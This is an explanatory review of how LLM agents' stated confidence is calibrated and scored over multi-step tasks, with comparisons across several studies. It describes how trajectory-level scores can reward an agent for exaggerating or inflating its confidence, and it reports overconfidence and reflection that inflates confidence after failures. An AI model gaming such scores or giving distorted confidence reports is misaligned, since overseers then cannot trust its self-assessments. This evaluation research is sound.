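$$s_k - p_k = \rho_k\,g_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}, \qquad g_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}.$$

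In the two-step example this gap is $0.2\rho$. If the mistakes always coincide, the bound is 0.20 and the actual error is 0.16.

The factor $g_k$ grows as flawless attempts become rare. It is about 0.33 when 90% of attempts are flawless and 3 when only 10% are, so even a weak correlation can have a large effect late in a long task. The bound is also least useful at that stage. With twenty steps and a success rate of 0.9 at each, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to make the bound exceed 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Estimating $s_k$ is also difficult late in a task, because few flawless attempts remain to estimate it from.

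In the formula, $\rho_k$ is positive when one mistake leads to another, so the simple product is too low, contrary to a common intuition about long tasks. Lin and colleagues infer that if a product of confidences is far above the success rate, positive correlation between mistakes cannot be the sole reason. Overconfidence at single steps is a more likely reason. For example, if an agent states a confidence of 0.95 for each of ten independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the product is 0.60, but the true chance that all ten succeed is 0.35.

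The bound also applies to average success rates, while an agent's confidences may vary from task to task. Suppose the agent writes 1.0 at both steps of an easy task and 0.6 at both steps of a hard one, and these match its success rates. If half of the tasks are easy and mistakes within a hard task are independent, the products, 1.00 and 0.36, are both correct. Their average, 0.68, is the overall success rate, but multiplying the two average step rates gives 0.64. The confidences in this example already reflect the difficulty that makes mistakes coincide, which calibration at each step does not guarantee.

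### What the product rule leaves out

Zhang and colleagues also start from the exact calculation, but their product rule drops two conditions. Their derivation begins with the chance that the current action is right given that the trajectory contains no critical error so far, then replaces it with the chance that the action is right given the history alone. These can differ considerably if the agent has made a mistake that isn't visible in its history.

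The rule then multiplies by the agent's confidence in its earlier steps, without updating that confidence for the latest observation. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that it clicked on a waterproof jacket, and the product page then confirms that the jacket is waterproof. Its confidence in the click should rise to nearly 100%, but the rule still uses 70%.

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' claim that the probability of an error-free trajectory can never rise is only partly correct. The share of attempts that are still error-free can only fall or stay level as the attempts go on. But the probability that a particular attempt is error-free, given everything the agent has seen, can rise when new evidence supports its earlier steps.

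### The true success probability

The product rule and the bound both assume that a task succeeds exactly when every step does, which rules out recovery from mistakes. The true success probability, $q_t = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$, doesn't require this assumption because it depends only on the final outcome. It is also separate from anything the agent writes. Raghu and colleagues define it for a fixed agent, set of tasks and environment, so a different model or a less reliable search tool can change $q_t$ even when the history is the same.

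Suppose a shopping agent has a 0.5 chance of success after its search. It opens a product page, which is equally likely to show a good match, raising the chance to 0.7, or a doubtful one, lowering it to 0.3. The average of the two is still 0.5. This holds at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{t+1} \mid h_t] = q_t.$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. If we expected the next step to raise the chance of success, the present chance would already be higher. The same reasoning applies to the agent's own mistakes. A harmful action lowers $q_t$ because the earlier value included the chance that the agent would choose a better one.

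$q_t$ can therefore rise and fall many times within a single trajectory, but its average over a fixed set of trajectories stays at the overall success rate, apart from chance variation. If an agent's average confidence climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 over the same large set of attempts, the agent cannot be calibrated at both points. Resolution, however, should grow as the agent learns more. In the shopping example, the resolution of $q_t$ is 0 after the search, 0.04 on the product page, and 0.25 once the outcome is known.

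The average chance of success stays constant across steps only if the set of trajectories stays the same, and in practice trajectories end at different times. Suppose 70 of 100 attempts succeed. By step 20, 50 attempts have finished, all successfully, and 20 of the remaining 50 will succeed. The average chance of success is 0.70 at step 2, but 0.40 among the attempts still running at step 20.

The average fell only because the set of attempts changed, but on a chart it would look as if the agent's prospects had worsened. If we include the finished attempts, scoring each by its outcome, the average at step 20 is again $(50 + 20)/100 = 0.70$. On a task where failures end early, for example because the software crashes, the remaining attempts would look increasingly promising for the same reason.

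Even so, an agent should not keep its confidence at 0.70. An attempt's history includes whether it is still running at step 20, so a well-calibrated agent should write 0.40 on average for attempts that are. An agent that still writes 0.70 there is overconfident by 0.30.

### Theorem B: when honest forecasts score worse

T-BS reduces each trajectory to one confidence before scoring it. In Theorem B, Raghu and colleagues show that this can put honest forecasts at a disadvantage. Their example uses the same numbers as the shopping agent: the true success probability is 0.5 at the first step, then 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability.

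If the aggregator is the average, honest forecasts of 0.5 and then 0.7 or 0.3 give 0.6 or 0.4, although the chance of success at the end is 0.7 or 0.3. This error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score. An agent can avoid the penalty by writing 0.5 and then exaggerating to 0.9 or 0.1, which makes the average exactly 0.7 or 0.3.

If the aggregator is the minimum, honest forecasts give 0.5 when the product page shows a good match and 0.3 when it doesn't. The 0.5 is too low, since the correct value is 0.7. An agent that always writes 1.0 at the first step gets the correct 0.7 or 0.3, because that step no longer affects the minimum. The table shows the expected T-BS of all three sequences, where lower is better.

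| Forecasts | Last | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Exaggerated end: 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Inflated start: 1.0, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

When a trajectory is scored only on its last confidence, no distortion scores better than honest forecasts, but the inflated start scores equally well because earlier steps don't affect the score. An agent could report 1.0 at every earlier step of a doomed search without worsening its score, provided that its last forecast is right. The last confidence is therefore a reasonable basis for judging a finished attempt, but not for judging warnings along the way.

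The theorem also covers weighted averages and other strictly proper scores, such as the logarithmic score. It shows that distorted forecasts can score better than undistorted ones on some tasks, but not that existing agents distort their forecasts. The risk is greatest when developers train a model on such a score or use it to choose between prompts. The differences of 0.01 and 0.02 in the example are about as large as the standard error of T-BS with 140 trajectories, so a small test could easily miss them. A larger sample would not remove them, because they come from the aggregator rather than from chance.

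### Scoring every step

Raghu and colleagues propose to skip the aggregator and score each forecast against the final outcome. If $F_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, their Trajectory Proper Score (TPS) is

$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(F_t, Y),$$

where $S$ is a strictly proper score and the weights $w_t$ are positive and add up to 1. They write scores so that higher is better. $S$ can be the Brier score with a minus sign, $-(F_t - Y)^2$, or the logarithmic score, which is $\log F_t$ after a success and $\log(1 - F_t)$ after a failure.

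The default weights fall steadily from the first step to the last:

$$w_t = \frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)}.$$

For three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose the shopping agent reports confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 and then buys the wrong jacket. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.64 and 0.90, so its TPS is about −0.54. If it had bought the right jacket, the same forecasts would have scored about −0.09. Raghu and colleagues emphasise early steps because a badly scaled forecast there can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Someone who mainly cares about the final decision could use increasing weights instead.

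The proof that honesty is best looks at one step at a time. Once the history $h_t$ is fixed, the task succeeds with probability $q_t$, and a strictly proper score has its best expected value only at $F_t = q_t$. Any other forecast costs something on average. With the Brier score, the total cost of all departures from honesty is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{TPS}(q)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{TPS}(F)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(F_t - q_t)^2\bigr].$$

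No term in this sum can be negative, so a loss at one step cannot cancel a gain at another. Because every weight is positive, the sum is zero only if the forecast is honest at every step. This holds even though the steps share one outcome and may not be independent. With equal weights, the expected squared error is 0.23 for the honest sequence in the table, 0.25 for the one with the exaggerated end and 0.355 for the one with the inflated start.

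### What TPS needs

The proof requires the evaluator to fix the weights in advance, but the default weights depend on each trajectory's final length. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that, with these weights, the theorem applies only among trajectories of the same length. The final length is unknown while the agent is running, and it often correlates with failure.

The effect can be large. Suppose every success takes 10 steps and every failure takes 50. The first forecast then has a weight of 0.18 in successful attempts and 0.04 in failed ones. An agent with a true 0.5 chance of success would get its best expected score by reporting 0.82, because the score penalises optimism much less than pessimism. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid this problem, but they make longer trajectories contribute more to the total.

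TPS also treats each number as a forecast of final success. Raghu and colleagues' prompts for two sets of factual questions define confidence as the probability that the agent will eventually solve the task from its current state. They say they use the same definition on every benchmark, but the prompts they print for WebShop and the customer-service tasks of Tau2-Bench specify only a number between 0 and 1. If the model responded to those prompts by rating its current action, a poor TPS would partly reflect a misunderstood question.

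The choice of $S$ also matters because all strictly proper scores reward honest forecasts but penalise errors differently. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so Raghu and colleagues clipped forecasts to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. Even then, a forecast of 1.00 before a failure receives a logarithmic penalty of about 13.8, compared with 3.0 for a forecast of 0.95, so a few such forecasts can dominate the average.

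They also use a family of scores with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and suggest that setting $\alpha < \beta$ can put more emphasis on overconfident forecasts of success. Their example, Beta(2,4), does the opposite at the extremes. According to their formulas, the penalty for predicting certain success before a failure is 1/60, half the penalty for predicting certain failure before a success.

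A single TPS value does not indicate whether an agent was overconfident or underconfident, or at which step this happened. Like T-BS, it shifts with the agent's success rate, and it requires a binary outcome, which excludes tasks with partial credit.

### Trajectories without an outcome

A trajectory that hits a step or compute limit before succeeding has failed if the forecasts refer to success within that limit. If they refer to success without the limit, its outcome is unknown, and statisticians call it censored. Leaving out censored trajectories makes the evaluation depend on the attempts that finish, which are often the easier ones.

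To score such a trajectory, Raghu and colleagues replace the missing outcome with the true success probability at the stopping point. If the trajectory stops at step $Z$, its score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{Z} w_t\bigl[q_Z\,S(F_t, 1) + (1 - q_Z)\,S(F_t, 0)\bigr].$$

If $q_Z$ is 0.3, for example, each forecast receives 30% of the score it would get after a success and 70% of the score it would get after a failure. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected squared error of $0.3 \times 0.16 + 0.7 \times 0.36 = 0.30$. Each step keeps its weight from the full trajectory, with no increase to make up for missing steps. On average, this scoring gives the same result as knowing the outcomes, so honest forecasts remain uniquely best for the steps the evaluator can see, but the evaluator can learn nothing about forecasts the agent never made.

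This reasoning holds only if the limit is unrelated to the agent's chance of success, given its history so far. A limit of 30 steps set in advance meets this condition. A monitor that stops attempts because they look bad can violate it, and so can software that ends an attempt when the software cannot read the agent's command. Raghu and colleagues therefore exclude attempts that end in unreadable output.

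The harder requirement is knowing $q_Z$. One can restart the agent from the stopping point several times and count the successes, but this takes more compute and an environment that can resume from exactly that state. Another option is to train a separate model to estimate $q_Z$ from other trajectories. This model and the confidence method under test must not use the same estimates, or the evaluation would partly compare the method with itself. If the estimate of $q_Z$ is wrong, forecasts that match it will score better than forecasts that match the true value.

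When no estimate is available, Raghu and colleagues set $q_Z$ to 0, which treats every censored trajectory as a failure. The best forecast is then the probability that the agent will succeed before the limit. If an agent has a 0.6 chance of eventual success and a third of those successes would come after the limit, a forecast of 0.4 scores better than one of 0.6. Assuming failure doesn't always worsen the score, however. An agent that wrote 0.2 throughout a censored trajectory scores better when the evaluator assumes failure than when the evaluator allows for possible success.

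### Calibration at checkpoints

TPS shows how good the forecasts are overall, but a developer may also want to know where along a trajectory they go wrong. Lin and colleagues define Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error (TC-ECE) for this purpose. The evaluator chooses a set of checkpoints in each trajectory, such as every fifth step, and pairs the forecast at each checkpoint with the trajectory's final outcome. The rule for choosing checkpoints must not depend on the forecasts. After sorting all $n_{\text{ck}}$ pairs into bins by forecast, one computes

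$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n_{\text{ck}}}\,\Bigl|\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{(j,t) \in \mathcal{I}_m} Y^{(j)} - \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{(j,t) \in \mathcal{I}_m} F_t^{(j)}\Bigr|,$$

where $\mathcal{I}_m$ contains the $n_m$ pairs in bin $m$, and $j$ numbers the trajectories. Unlike T-ECE, this uses forecasts from the middle of a trajectory as the agent wrote them, with no aggregator. It also works for forecasts from any source, including a product of step confidences, because it compares them with observed outcomes and makes no assumption about how steps combine.

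However, pooling the checkpoints can hide errors. Suppose the agent writes 0.60 at both step 2 and step 20 in the 100 attempts, of which 50 finish early. At step 2 the success rate is 70%, so the agent is underconfident by 0.10. The success rate is 40% among the 50 attempts that reach step 20, so the agent is overconfident there by 0.20. The 150 pairs contain $70 + 20 = 90$ successes, a rate of 0.60, so TC-ECE is 0.

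The error also depends on how checkpoints are weighted. The formula weights every checkpoint equally, so each of the 50 long attempts counts twice. Lin and colleagues also report a version that weights every trajectory equally. In the example, this version gives a weighted success rate of 0.70 and an error of 0.10 instead of 0.

A forecast counts as calibrated over the trajectory only if it is calibrated at each checkpoint, among the attempts that reach that checkpoint. Calculating the error for each step or group of steps and reporting the average and maximum, here 0.15 and 0.20, comes closer to this standard. The signed gaps, −0.10 and +0.20, also show that the agent is underconfident early and overconfident late.

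Grouping steps by the share of the trajectory completed, such as the last quarter, is less useful for live monitoring because the final length is unknown until the agent finishes. Live monitoring can instead use the step number or the share of a fixed step budget used so far.

Few attempts reach the latest checkpoints, so separate scores are least reliable there. Sampling noise inflates each group's error, and the maximum error tends to come from the noisiest group. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the observed maximum with the maximum that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get from groups of the same size. If a group is too small for a binned error, they advise publishing its signed gap and number of attempts rather than dropping it, since late checkpoints may have the largest errors.

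Like T-ECE in Theorem A, TC-ECE does not measure resolution, even when evaluators calculate it separately for each checkpoint. A forecaster that writes 0.70 at step 2 and 0.40 at step 20 has no calibration error at either step, although it uses only the step number. Lin and colleagues therefore compare an agent's confidence with a baseline of this kind, and report a Brier score over all checkpoints alongside TC-ECE. This score is close to a TPS with squared errors, but it weights every checkpoint equally, regardless of trajectory length, so honest forecasts still score best even when length depends on the outcome.

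In the example, the forecaster that knows only the step number has a checkpoint Brier score of 0.22. Another forecaster might recognise at step 2 which attempts will finish quickly, and give those a confidence of 1.0 and the others 0.40. Neither forecaster has any calibration error at either checkpoint, but the second has a lower Brier score of 0.16.

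## Experiments that vary the agent or the question

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues published T-ECE and T-BS results for seven agent designs on the same 140 household tasks from ALFWorld and 140 shopping tasks from WebShop, with at most 50 steps per attempt. In February, Kaddour and colleagues varied when and how they asked about success. In June, Matsnev tested the memory design again on five models.

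### Seven agent designs

Zhang and colleagues compared seven agent designs. The simplest, ReAct, reasons and acts without checking itself. Reflexion writes down lessons from failed attempts, and they scored it on its third attempt, after two failures. Self-Reflection rechecks every action. CoT-SC samples six proposals at each step and takes the most common action. Zhang and colleagues designed the other three themselves. One keeps confidences and explanations in memory, one reflects when confidence is low but does not keep the confidence afterwards, and one both keeps them in memory and reflects when confidence is low.

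They list seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but do not specify which one produced these results. CoT-SC breaks ties by token probability, so the model probably returns these probabilities. In a separate test of reflection thresholds, the success rate was 87.9% at the default threshold with the full history. This is far above the main results on either benchmark, so the test probably used another model or setup.

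It is also unclear how the baselines produced their confidences. The published ReAct prompt contains no instruction to state one, yet the log of a ReAct attempt has a confidence at every step. Matsnev credits Zhang and colleagues with a version of ReAct that outputs a confidence and then discards it, so they may have used that version. For CoT-SC, they do not explain which confidence goes with the winning action.

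The table gives their results for the last confidence of each trajectory.

| Design | ALFWorld success | T-ECE | T-BS | AUROC | WebShop success | T-ECE | T-BS | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.258 | 0.913 | 29.3% | 0.335 | 0.288 | 0.863 |
| Reflexion | 67.9% | 0.279 | 0.237 | 0.925 | 30.7% | 0.352 | 0.275 | 0.840 |
| Self-Reflection | 66.4% | 0.264 | 0.227 | 0.922 | 33.4% | 0.310 | 0.278 | 0.855 |
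| CoT-SC | 69.5% | 0.185 | 0.224 | 0.948 | 37.1% | 0.225 | 0.263 | 0.861 |
| Memory only | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.220 | 0.963 | 31.4% | 0.185 | 0.245 | 0.865 |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.958 | 38.6% | 0.209 | 0.231 | 0.874 |
| Memory and reflection | 74.3% | 0.174 | 0.218 | 0.968 | 42.9% | 0.188 | 0.242 | 0.888 |

The paper's text gives the last design's WebShop success rate as 42.5%, but its table gives 42.9%, which matches the reported 13.6-point gain over ReAct.

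### Memory against reflection

Memory alone has a lower T-ECE than reflection alone but a higher T-BS, on both benchmarks and under all three aggregators. When the combined design is included, memory has the lowest T-ECE in four of the six combinations of benchmark and aggregator, and reflection has the lowest T-BS in three. Zhang and colleagues' description of memory as the best-calibrated design and reflection as the one with the best Brier score is therefore only partly true. With the minimum confidence on ALFWorld, the combined design is best on both metrics, with a T-ECE of 0.093 and a T-BS of 0.176.

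The three aggregators use the same trajectories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments would be. With 140 tasks, the success rate alone has a standard error of about four percentage points, and this uncertainty carries over to T-ECE. The drop from 0.306 for ReAct to 0.109 for memory on ALFWorld is much too large to be chance. The difference between memory (0.185) and the combined design (0.188) on WebShop is far smaller than this uncertainty. The T-BS differences between memory and reflection, 0.018 on ALFWorld and 0.014 on WebShop, are about as large as the standard error of a single T-BS.

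Memory and reflection also seem to lower T-ECE in different ways. If an agent is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its success rate plus its T-ECE. Zhang and colleagues do not publish average last confidences, so the values below are calculated on this assumption.

| Design | ALFWorld, average confidence | WebShop, average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.94 | 0.63 |
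| Memory only | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Reflection only | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Memory and reflection | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Memory appears to make the agent much less confident while barely changing its success rate. This fits Zhang and colleagues' confidence curves for ALFWorld, where the memory-only agent is consistently less confident than the combined one. The combined agent is nearly as confident as ReAct and succeeds more often. On WebShop, its T-ECE is 0.147 lower than ReAct's and its success rate is 0.136 higher, so almost all of the improvement in calibration could come from the higher success rate rather than from lower confidence.

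Within a single design, changing the aggregator can improve calibration but worsen ranking. For the combined design on ALFWorld, replacing the last confidence with the minimum cuts T-ECE from 0.174 to 0.093, but AUROC falls from 0.968 to 0.791. ReAct's AUROC falls from 0.913 to 0.667 with the same change. The last confidence may rank trajectories so well because the agent writes it when success and failure are already easy to tell apart. In a successful ALFWorld attempt, the last action completes the task, while a failed attempt usually ends at the step limit with the agent still searching. A high AUROC at that point shows that the agent can tell finishing from being stuck, which is of little use as an early warning.

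### The base-rate forecast on both benchmarks

On ALFWorld, the combined design has a worse T-BS than the base-rate forecast (0.218 against 0.191). On WebShop, it does about as well as the base-rate forecast (0.242 against 0.245), while ReAct does much worse (0.288 against 0.207). The base-rate forecast has a higher T-BS for the combined design than for ReAct because the combined design succeeds more often. Success rates on WebShop are below 50%, so a higher rate makes outcomes harder to predict with a constant.

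This comparison requires the success rates and the Brier scores to come from the same trajectories. The success rates do match a separate breakdown of outcomes in the paper, but the ALFWorld scores of the combined design fit together poorly. With $\bar{C}$ for the average confidence, $\bar{y}$ for the success rate, and $d$ for the average confidence of successes minus that of failures, one can write

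$$\text{T-BS} = (\bar{C} - \bar{y})^2 + \text{Var}(C) + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})(1-2d).$$

The gap between $\bar{C}$ and $\bar{y}$ cannot exceed T-ECE, so its square is at most $0.174^2 \approx 0.030$. If successes averaged 0.10 more confidence than failures, and both groups followed bell curves narrow enough to give the reported AUROC of 0.968, T-BS could be at most about 0.19. To reach the reported 0.218, the two averages would have to differ by only about 0.01. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with the published log, where the agent writes only multiples of 0.05.

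These scores could also come from a less common distribution, with many successes rated low, or from tables that draw on different runs. The step confidences would show which explanation is right. Until someone can check them, the finding that the combined design forecasts worse than a constant on ALFWorld is provisional.

### What reflection does to success and confidence

The evidence that the combined design completes more tasks is stronger than the evidence about its confidence. Of the 140 ALFWorld tasks, the combined design solved 20 that ReAct did not, and ReAct solved five that the combined design did not. Both solved the same 84 others, and neither solved the remaining 31. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to five would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

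The design corrected 39% of ReAct's failures and lost about 6% of its successes. Zhang and colleagues give these figures as 14.3% and 3.6%, but those are percentages of all tasks. On DeepResearch Bench, their method scored 51.97 using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also graded the reports. The research system that the method builds on scored 50.62.

Reflection almost always raised confidence. In the threshold test, with the default threshold of 0.85 and a memory of five steps, the agent reflected at 43.3% of steps. Its confidence rose in 98.8% of those cases, from an average of 0.750 to 0.871. Because the agent can revise its answer until its stated confidence passes the threshold, some of this rise would occur even if reflection did nothing useful.

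Zhang and colleagues also found that reflection often raised confidence more in failed attempts than in successful ones. Part of their explanation is that successful attempts typically start with confidence above 0.9, which leaves little room for it to rise. In difficult tasks, the agent could start with justified doubt, invent a plausible plan and then rate it highly, with confidence rising from 0.5 to 0.9, for example. They call this "Delusional Confirmation".

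For anyone monitoring such an agent, a warning at 0.5 was correct, but the memory then stores the 0.9. The combined design has a higher T-ECE on ALFWorld than memory alone (0.174 against 0.109), which is consistent with reflection undoing some of the caution that memory introduced. An evaluator could test this by scoring the confidences from before and after reflection on the same trajectories, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

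### The memory design on five models

In June 2026, Matsnev studied whether agents can recognise vague requests. The study also contains the most direct test of the memory design, because two of its agents differ only in whether they keep their earlier confidences and explanations. Each agent attempted 100 tasks per benchmark. The table shows how results change when the agent keeps this information instead of forgetting it, with AUROC calculated from the last confidence.

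| Model | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld AUROC | WebShop success | WebShop AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.5% → 68.5% | 0.849 → 0.949 | 31.9% → 41.8% | 0.861 → 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 72.9% → 70.8% | 0.879 → 0.765 | 23.0% → 8.1% | 0.790 → 0.720 |
| GLM-4.7 | 83.1% → 70.9% | 0.762 → 0.698 | 23.0% → 17.8% | 0.860 → 0.799 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.1% → 38.9% | 0.899 → 0.536 | 15.0% → 18.0% | 0.866 → 0.925 |
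| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.4% → 33.3% | 0.860 → 0.715 | 8.9% → 7.8% | 0.862 → 0.869 |

For GPT-5.1, the results resemble those of Zhang and colleagues. Memory reduced ECE on WebShop from 0.484 to 0.256 and the Brier score on ALFWorld from 0.320 to 0.217. A constant forecast of 68.5% would also score almost exactly 0.217 on ALFWorld.

The other models did not benefit in the same way. On ALFWorld, memory lowered AUROC and success for all four models. It also worsened the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.203 for DeepSeek, from 0.131 to 0.225 for GLM and from 0.370 to 0.534 for Qwen. On WebShop, ECE rose for DeepSeek (0.451 to 0.583) and Qwen (0.523 to 0.562) and barely changed for GLM (0.459 to 0.448). Rereading earlier confidences may make one model more cautious and inflate another's confidence.

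Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since each success rate has a standard error of around five points, but chance can hardly explain a fall in AUROC from 0.899 to 0.536. The results must also leave out some attempts, because rates such as 57.5% cannot come from exactly 100 tasks. Matsnev's WebShop and ALFWorld prompts, unlike those of Zhang and colleagues, encourage the agent to ask for clarification when a goal is ambiguous. Even so, a method that reliably improved calibration should not have made it worse for most models on ALFWorld.

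In Matsnev's plots, which use the last confidence, every model was overconfident with both agents, stating confidence above its success rate. For GPT-5.1, ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across five benchmarks. Average success over all models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.8% when the agent kept its confidences, and to 27.0% when it also had to rate how clear the request was. Each average covers roughly 2,500 attempts, so differences of 0.8 points could be due to chance and are weak evidence that the extra questions distract the agent.

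Memory did help agents notice missing information. In one set of ALFWorld tasks, Matsnev removed the object or its destination from half of the requests, as in "put a mug somewhere". Agents were scored by F1, which combines the share of their clarifying questions that were justified with the share of vague requests that they caught. Averaged over the five models, F1 was 0.39 for the agent that forgot its confidences, 0.50 for the one that kept them, and 0.68 for the one with a separate rating of the request. An agent that asked for clarification on every task would score 0.67, so even the best of these scores is modest.

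### A step counter as a rival

Matsnev also tested how much of the apparent skill at predicting failure comes from trajectory length. For GPT-5.1, the product of an agent's real confidences on ALFWorld had an AUROC of 0.909 without memory and 0.962 with it. Matsnev then replaced every confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, and the product still reached 0.916 and 0.944. One divided by the number of steps scored higher than both products, at 0.957 and 0.976.

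The paper's formula takes the $T$-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean, but the results fit the plain product. The geometric mean of random numbers stays near 0.37 for most lengths, so it could not separate short attempts from long ones. The random scores also had an ECE of 0.565 where the success rate was 57.5%, which means nearly all were close to zero. Multiplying many random fractions without taking a root produces such scores.

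Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.913 to 0.968 for the last confidence on ALFWorld, but a count of steps reached 0.957 or more in Matsnev's runs on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues may have used a different model, and unlike a product of confidences, the last confidence doesn't depend mechanically on the number of steps. Even so, an AUROC above 0.9 on ALFWorld is not impressive unless it beats that of a step count.

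Length mattered less on WebShop and REAL. On WebShop, the step count had an AUROC of 0.735 without memory and 0.827 with it, somewhat below the real product's 0.781 and 0.849. On REAL, a benchmark of simulated websites, the step count's AUROC was 0.529 without memory and 0.375 with it, so length gave no useful warning of failure.

### Asking before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 programming tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro. The reference solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. The table shows the average estimate from each model's judging agents, followed by AUROC.

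| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% solved) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% solved) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| After 50% of the steps | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| After 75% of the steps | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
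| After the work, with a search for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

All but one of the average estimates are above the success rate, often by 30 points or more. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 0.3. A base-rate forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from estimates made before or after the work were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

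The exception is Claude's estimate after 75% of the steps, which was too low. Claude's average estimate fell from above its success rate to below it, so its ECE improved from 0.38 before the work to 0.19 halfway through. Over the same period, its AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate solved tasks from failed ones, fell from 0.64 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

Kaddour and colleagues call this decline "cold feet". Confidence dropped during the work in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's, and it dropped by similar amounts whether or not the attempt succeeded. The only statistically significant difference was that Claude's confidence fell more in successful attempts (0.46 on average) than in failed ones (0.38). Stopping the attempts with the steepest declines would therefore have stopped slightly more of the successful ones.

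Confidence jumped back up once the judging agent saw the finished code change. Claude's average rose from 17% to 61% on the same set of tasks, where the true success rate was 27%. The finished change may simply look convincing. In one task for the web browser qutebrowser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because it did not know the exact name of a setting. After the work, it gave 82% because the logic "seems sound", but the change failed.

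For all three models, AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it, although the agent had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are not significant. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Gemini's ranking scores are even less certain because it solved only 22 tasks. This uncertainty does not affect the large gap between estimates and success rates.

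### Asking for bugs

Instructing the judging agent to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Lowering every estimate by a fixed amount might have reduced ECE similarly, so Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop in estimates separately for solved and failed tasks.

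| Model | Fall on solved tasks | Fall on failed tasks | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new question acted almost exactly like a fixed discount on confidence. Platt scaling applied to the ordinary estimates did far better, reaching an ECE of 0.01. Even a perfect constant forecast would have an expected ECE of about 0.04 on 100 tasks, so the correction may have been fitted to the same tasks used to score it. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, as expected if the agent were finding real bugs. This pattern is promising, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

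Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE to 0.32, with an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher one raised AUROC to 0.68 but increased ECE to 0.44. Claude showed the same trade-off between calibration and ranking. Someone who only needs to choose which tasks to review might prefer the higher estimate, even though it is less well calibrated.

Kaddour and colleagues also considered whether models are overconfident because they favour their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average confidence of 0.74 to its own changes and 0.51 to Gemini's, while Gemini gave 0.72 to its own and 0.91 to GPT-5.2-Codex's. All four averages were too high, so favouritism cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence.

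A later experiment, reported in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (October 2026), had four models draft answers to single questions from Humanity's Last Exam, then check the claim they were least sure of before submitting. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank by 11 to 21 points. Accuracy also rose, which narrows the gap by itself, so not all of the change reflects better self-assessment. On 30 programming tasks, the full method solved a net six more tasks, but simpler habits such as saving work regularly and reviewing changes accounted for five of them.

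### Later models

Newer models can be much better calibrated, at least on some tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (September 2026) compared written confidence with other methods in tests that include ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which an agent carries out science experiments. Across three of its benchmarks, ECE was between 0.23 and 0.26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 0.11 and 0.14 for its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower ECE than either, between 0.04 and 0.06.

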